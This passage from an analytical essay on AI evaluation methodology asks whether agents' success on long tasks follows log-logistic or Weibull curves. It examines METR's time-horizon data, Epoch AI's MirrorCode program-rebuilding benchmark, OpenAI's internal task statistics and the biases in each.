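By the earlier calculation, telling the log-logistic and Weibull curves apart takes about 55 independent tasks, each ten times as long as the agent's horizon, even under ideal conditions. If the horizon is 40 hours, each task would take a person 400 hours, or ten working weeks. One human attempt at all 55 would take 22,000 hours, almost nine times as long as all the baselines for TH1 combined.

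Estimated task lengths would make the result harder to interpret. A high success rate on the longest tasks could come from a heavy tail or from overestimated lengths. A rate close to zero would be better evidence for the Weibull curve, because random errors in the lengths would normally push the rate up. But METR would first have to rule out the possibility that agents failed because the long tasks were more open-ended.

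Kinniment and colleagues report robustness checks and include appendices on difficulty estimation, baselines and diagnostics for the time horizons. These can show whether the horizons depend on particular tasks or assumptions, but they cannot replace results on tasks that take several hundred hours.

The longer horizon changes which forecasts depend on the choice of curve. The table shows success rates for an agent with a 40-hour horizon, assuming its curve has the same shape as in the earlier example.

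| Task length | Exponential | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours (four weeks) | 6% | 23% | 16% |
| 400 hours (ten weeks) | 0.1% | 12% | 3% |
| 2,000 hours (about a year) | Practically zero | 3% | 0.002% |

For an agent with a 4-hour horizon, the log-logistic success rate on a four-week (160-hour) task is more than 400 times the Weibull rate. With a 40-hour horizon, it is about one and a half times the Weibull rate, and the two curves differ greatly only on tasks of several months or a year. If the true horizon is 28 hours instead of 40, the success rates on the four-week task fall to about 18% (log-logistic) and 10% (Weibull). For tasks of that length, an error of this size in the horizon therefore matters about as much as the choice between these two curves.

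### Rebuilding existing software

Designing a long task is easier when someone has already built what the agent has to make. METR and Epoch AI used this idea in MirrorCode, which METR funded. The agent has to write a program that behaves exactly like an existing one, without access to the original source code or the internet. The existing program shows that the task is possible, and its output provides the right answers.

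In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, an agent's program must also pass tests the agent has never seen, so it can't succeed by storing a list of expected outputs. The benchmark has 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics.

*MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented its first results in April as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines with more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 later did it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At the rate of about $60 per hour that METR spent on its baselines for TH1, one human attempt would cost roughly $5,000 to $40,000.

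That estimate is so wide that the result is hard to use. Suppose we extend the two curves Barry fitted to Opus 4.6's results on TH1.1. A success on gotree is about 1.5 times as probable under the log-logistic curve as under the Weibull if the task takes a person 2 weeks (80 hours), and about 16 times as probable if it takes 17 weeks (680 hours). The same run could therefore be either weak or fairly strong evidence for a heavy tail.

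The run's success is also debatable. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on one unusual case in a rarely used command. Epoch AI sensibly counts them as near-perfect, but on a strict pass/fail scale they would be failures, and a failure slightly favours the Weibull curve.

The complete benchmark is more informative than this one program. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that Opus 4.7 led with 56% of the tasks solved, and estimated that the hardest programs would take a person weeks to months. Every model still failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. This fits with agents having partly saturated MirrorCode before it was finished, when they could already solve the smaller programs but not the largest ones.

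A score of 56% is an average over programs of very different sizes, so it doesn't show the shape of the curve, but an analyst could plot success against the number of lines in each program. Suppose that the time a human needs follows a power law, so that doubling the number of lines always multiplies the time by the same factor, such as 2.2. A curve that is log-logistic or Weibull in hours then has the same form in lines, with only its steepness changed. The analyst could therefore compare the two forms without knowing how many hours any program takes.

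In practice, 25 programs are too few for this. Some code also takes much longer to write per line than other code, and the extra scatter would flatten the curve. Running each program many times adds little information. Epoch AI's leaderboard uses 15 medium and large programs, each in two programming languages with three runs per language, for 90 runs in all. If runs on the same program were as similar as those in the experiment with 128 coding tasks, the 90 runs would give only about as much information as 21 runs on different programs.

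Limits on running time could also distort results, mainly on the longest tasks. One of the largest MirrorCode tasks kept an agent working for 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI's leaderboard now stops each attempt after 7 days or 10 billion tokens, the small units of text that models process. Success on the longest tasks could then drop sharply because agents hit this limit, even if they would have finished with a larger budget. Epoch AI notes that runs on many other software benchmarks cost only $1 to $10 per task, even for tasks that would take a person weeks.

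The other main source of bias is that the target programs are open source, so the models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. This suggests that memorisation does not explain most of the successes, though Epoch AI cannot rule out that it helped.

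Even without memorisation, rebuilding a program is an unusually well-defined job. The agent never has to decide what the program should do or revise it after late feedback from a customer. MirrorCode can show how success falls with length for this kind of work, but researchers should not simply add its results to TH1.1 to supply more long tasks, because length would then be confounded with the type of work.

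Cotra described other projects with a clear target, in which agents wrote a web browser and a C compiler and ported a huge game. Each would take people many weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than a naive reading of the agents' horizons suggested. These projects show that agents sometimes succeed at very long tasks, which is evidence against the exponential curve if the estimated lengths are roughly right. They don't give a success rate, because people are more likely to publicise successes than failures.

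### Setting lengths without timing people

Writing a long task can be easier than finding out how long it takes. One person who contributed a roughly 20-hour task to METR said it was fairly easy to write.

METR's researchers are working on ways to do without human baselines. One is to have an AI model estimate task lengths, after calibrating it on tasks that people have completed. Each new estimate then costs almost nothing. But METR has hardly any completion times above 8 hours for the calibration, so the model, like the human experts, could be accurate for tasks of 2 hours and wrong for tasks of 2 weeks.

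Even a moderate error could change the conclusion. For our agent with a 4-hour horizon, the success rate falls to 12% at about 20 hours on the Weibull curve and at 40 hours on the log-logistic curve. If the estimated task lengths were correct for short tasks but double the true lengths for the longest ones, an agent that follows a Weibull curve could appear to follow a log-logistic one.

An AI estimator could also make the opposite mistake, giving longer estimates to tasks that are difficult for AI models even when people can do them quickly. Some of the difference in difficulty between tasks of the same length would then look like a difference in length, making the fitted curve too steep. Researchers can check for this bias on short tasks that have baselines, but it may differ on long ones.

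Another option is to measure difficulty without human times. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates model ability and benchmark difficulty from the models' results alone. Nguyen and Fithian explain that this makes it possible to combine many benchmarks, but the resulting scale is harder to interpret. It also cannot show how success changes with human time, because the calculation doesn't include human time.

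In an online discussion of METR's work, one commenter suggested a reporting standard. Benchmark makers would record how long people took, how skilled they were and what their time would cost, and anyone testing an agent would report its running time and cost. Analysts could then combine the results in one large meta-analysis, which could include far more tasks than METR can produce alone. But if most of the long tasks came from one benchmark, analysts could easily mistake the effects of its subject or scoring for an effect of task length.

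METR may be able to provide some evidence just by releasing more data. ErnestScribbler has asked for the data needed to test whether stronger contractors did the harder tasks. The answer could help correct the recorded task lengths and the growth trend. It would help much less with long tasks, because few of them have baselines to correct.

### Records of real work

People now give agents tasks of many lengths, and the software can keep a transcript of each session. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis that uses transcripts to estimate how much time coding agents save. Researchers could also use transcripts to study how success changes with task length, by estimating how long the person would have needed without the agent and checking whether the agent's result was good enough to keep.

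These records cover messy projects that would be very hard to turn into a test. They are also hard to score. A person may accept poor work because it is easy to repair, or stop a session because priorities changed. People also correct agents along the way. If someone steps in ten times during a two-day project, the agent may in effect have completed ten shorter tasks, and the record gives little evidence of what would have happened if it had worked alone.

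OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' work partly address this problem by counting only what agents did without help. In October 2026, its agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, November 2026).

The rise from 23% to 46% is close to what METR's trend would predict. The odds of success grew 2.85-fold, and if success in OpenAI's work fell as steeply with task length as it does on METR's suite, that would mean a horizon 3.3 times as long, or a doubling about every four months. The comparison is rough because the work also changed. In a September post in the same series, OpenAI wrote that its agents were taking on more and more complex tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If the 2-to-4-hour tasks also became harder, the agents improved by more than the figures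 show.

Success rates differed greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports 79% for monitoring the training of models and 25% for complex code for running trained models. The odds of success are 11 times as high for monitoring. With METR's average slope, making a task 16 times longer would reduce the odds by about the same factor. If one kind of work is more common among long tasks, a curve based on all of OpenAI's tasks could be badly misleading.

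### The dispute over real-world horizons

OpenAI also found that its models do worse on its employees' real tasks than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the difference is enormous. Naam extrapolated 80% horizons from METR's data and found that they were 33 times as long as the horizon for work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for work inside Google. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment by Naam, and 9 minutes at Google.

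Naam takes this as a sign that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. He is right that a company should not use METR's curve to predict agents' success rate on its own projects. But he calculated the 33-fold gap by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons, not by comparing one agent's measured results on two sets of tasks, so the gap includes errors in that conversion.

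METR and OpenAI may also be basing task lengths on different kinds of people. METR's lengths are how long tasks take capable newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on issues in METR's own software. If OpenAI's lengths are how long tasks take researchers who already know the project, multiplying them by 5 to 18 would reduce the gap from 33-fold to between about 2-fold and 7-fold. Messier work could explain the rest. This explanation is untested, but researchers could check it by timing newcomers on a sample of OpenAI's tasks.

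Neither company's horizon shows which curve is right. Suppose OpenAI's agents succeed on 80% of 16-minute tasks and 46% of tasks of about 2.8 hours, the middle of the 2-to-4-hour range on a logarithmic scale. A log-logistic curve and a Weibull curve can both fit these two points exactly, but at 160 hours the log-logistic curve gives a success rate of about 6% and the Weibull curve about 0.1%. A third point at 20 or 40 hours would be much more useful for telling the curves apart than greater precision at 2 to 4 hours.

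A large AI company could probably collect enough tasks of that length. The greater problem is that its researchers choose which tasks to give the agent. For example, 10 of 100 forty-hour tasks might suit the agent. If it attempted all 100 and succeeded on 3 of the suitable tasks and none of the others, its success rate would be 3%, as in our Weibull example. But if researchers recognised 72 of the unsuitable tasks and did those themselves, the agent would get 28 tasks and still succeed on 3. Its recorded success rate would then be 11%, almost the same as on the log-logistic curve.

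A company could remove this bias by choosing tasks at random from its planned work, writing down an estimated length and a definition of success for each before anyone starts, and letting an agent attempt them all without help. Collecting more records would not remove it. Choosing tasks this way would take much less work than creating them from scratch, but researchers would still need time to check the results, and the lengths would still be estimates unless people did some of the same tasks.

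### Whether human time remains a useful scale

Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly straight relation between human time and difficulty on METR's suite, but it may not continue for longer tasks. Human time may therefore become a poorer guide to difficulty, even with accurate lengths and unbiased samples. A month-long project that consists mostly of familiar work could be little harder for an agent than a week-long one, while one that depends on an early decision whose effects appear only weeks later could be far harder.

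The success curve would level off between a week and a month in the first case and drop suddenly in the second. Neither the log-logistic nor the Weibull curve can bend in these ways, so one of them could fit the data better at 40 hours and still be wrong at 400 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing two diagnostic plots with every set of horizons, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. One plots each task's estimated difficulty against its human time. It would reveal any new flat stretch, where human time hardly predicts difficulty. The other shows each agent's whole success curve, so readers can see how much a longer horizon changes the agent's chances of success on other tasks. These plots cover only the lengths for which researchers have tasks, so each extension to longer tasks needs its own check.

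Kwa doubts that METR should keep extending the scale indefinitely, partly because long tasks are hard to make and time. He also thinks that an agent's effect on the world depends more on how much it speeds people up than on its time horizon. In his view, METR may be able to tell whether next year's models make people ten times as productive, but not whether their horizon is longer than 200 hours.

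METR has also begun to measure speed-ups. According to Newsroom America, METR found in a heavily redacted study from November 2026 that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. These measurements include collaboration and open-ended work that METR's task suites leave out. But people can get a twofold speed-up by checking an agent every hour and repairing its mistakes, so the speed-up can't be used to work out how often the agent could finish a month-long project alone.
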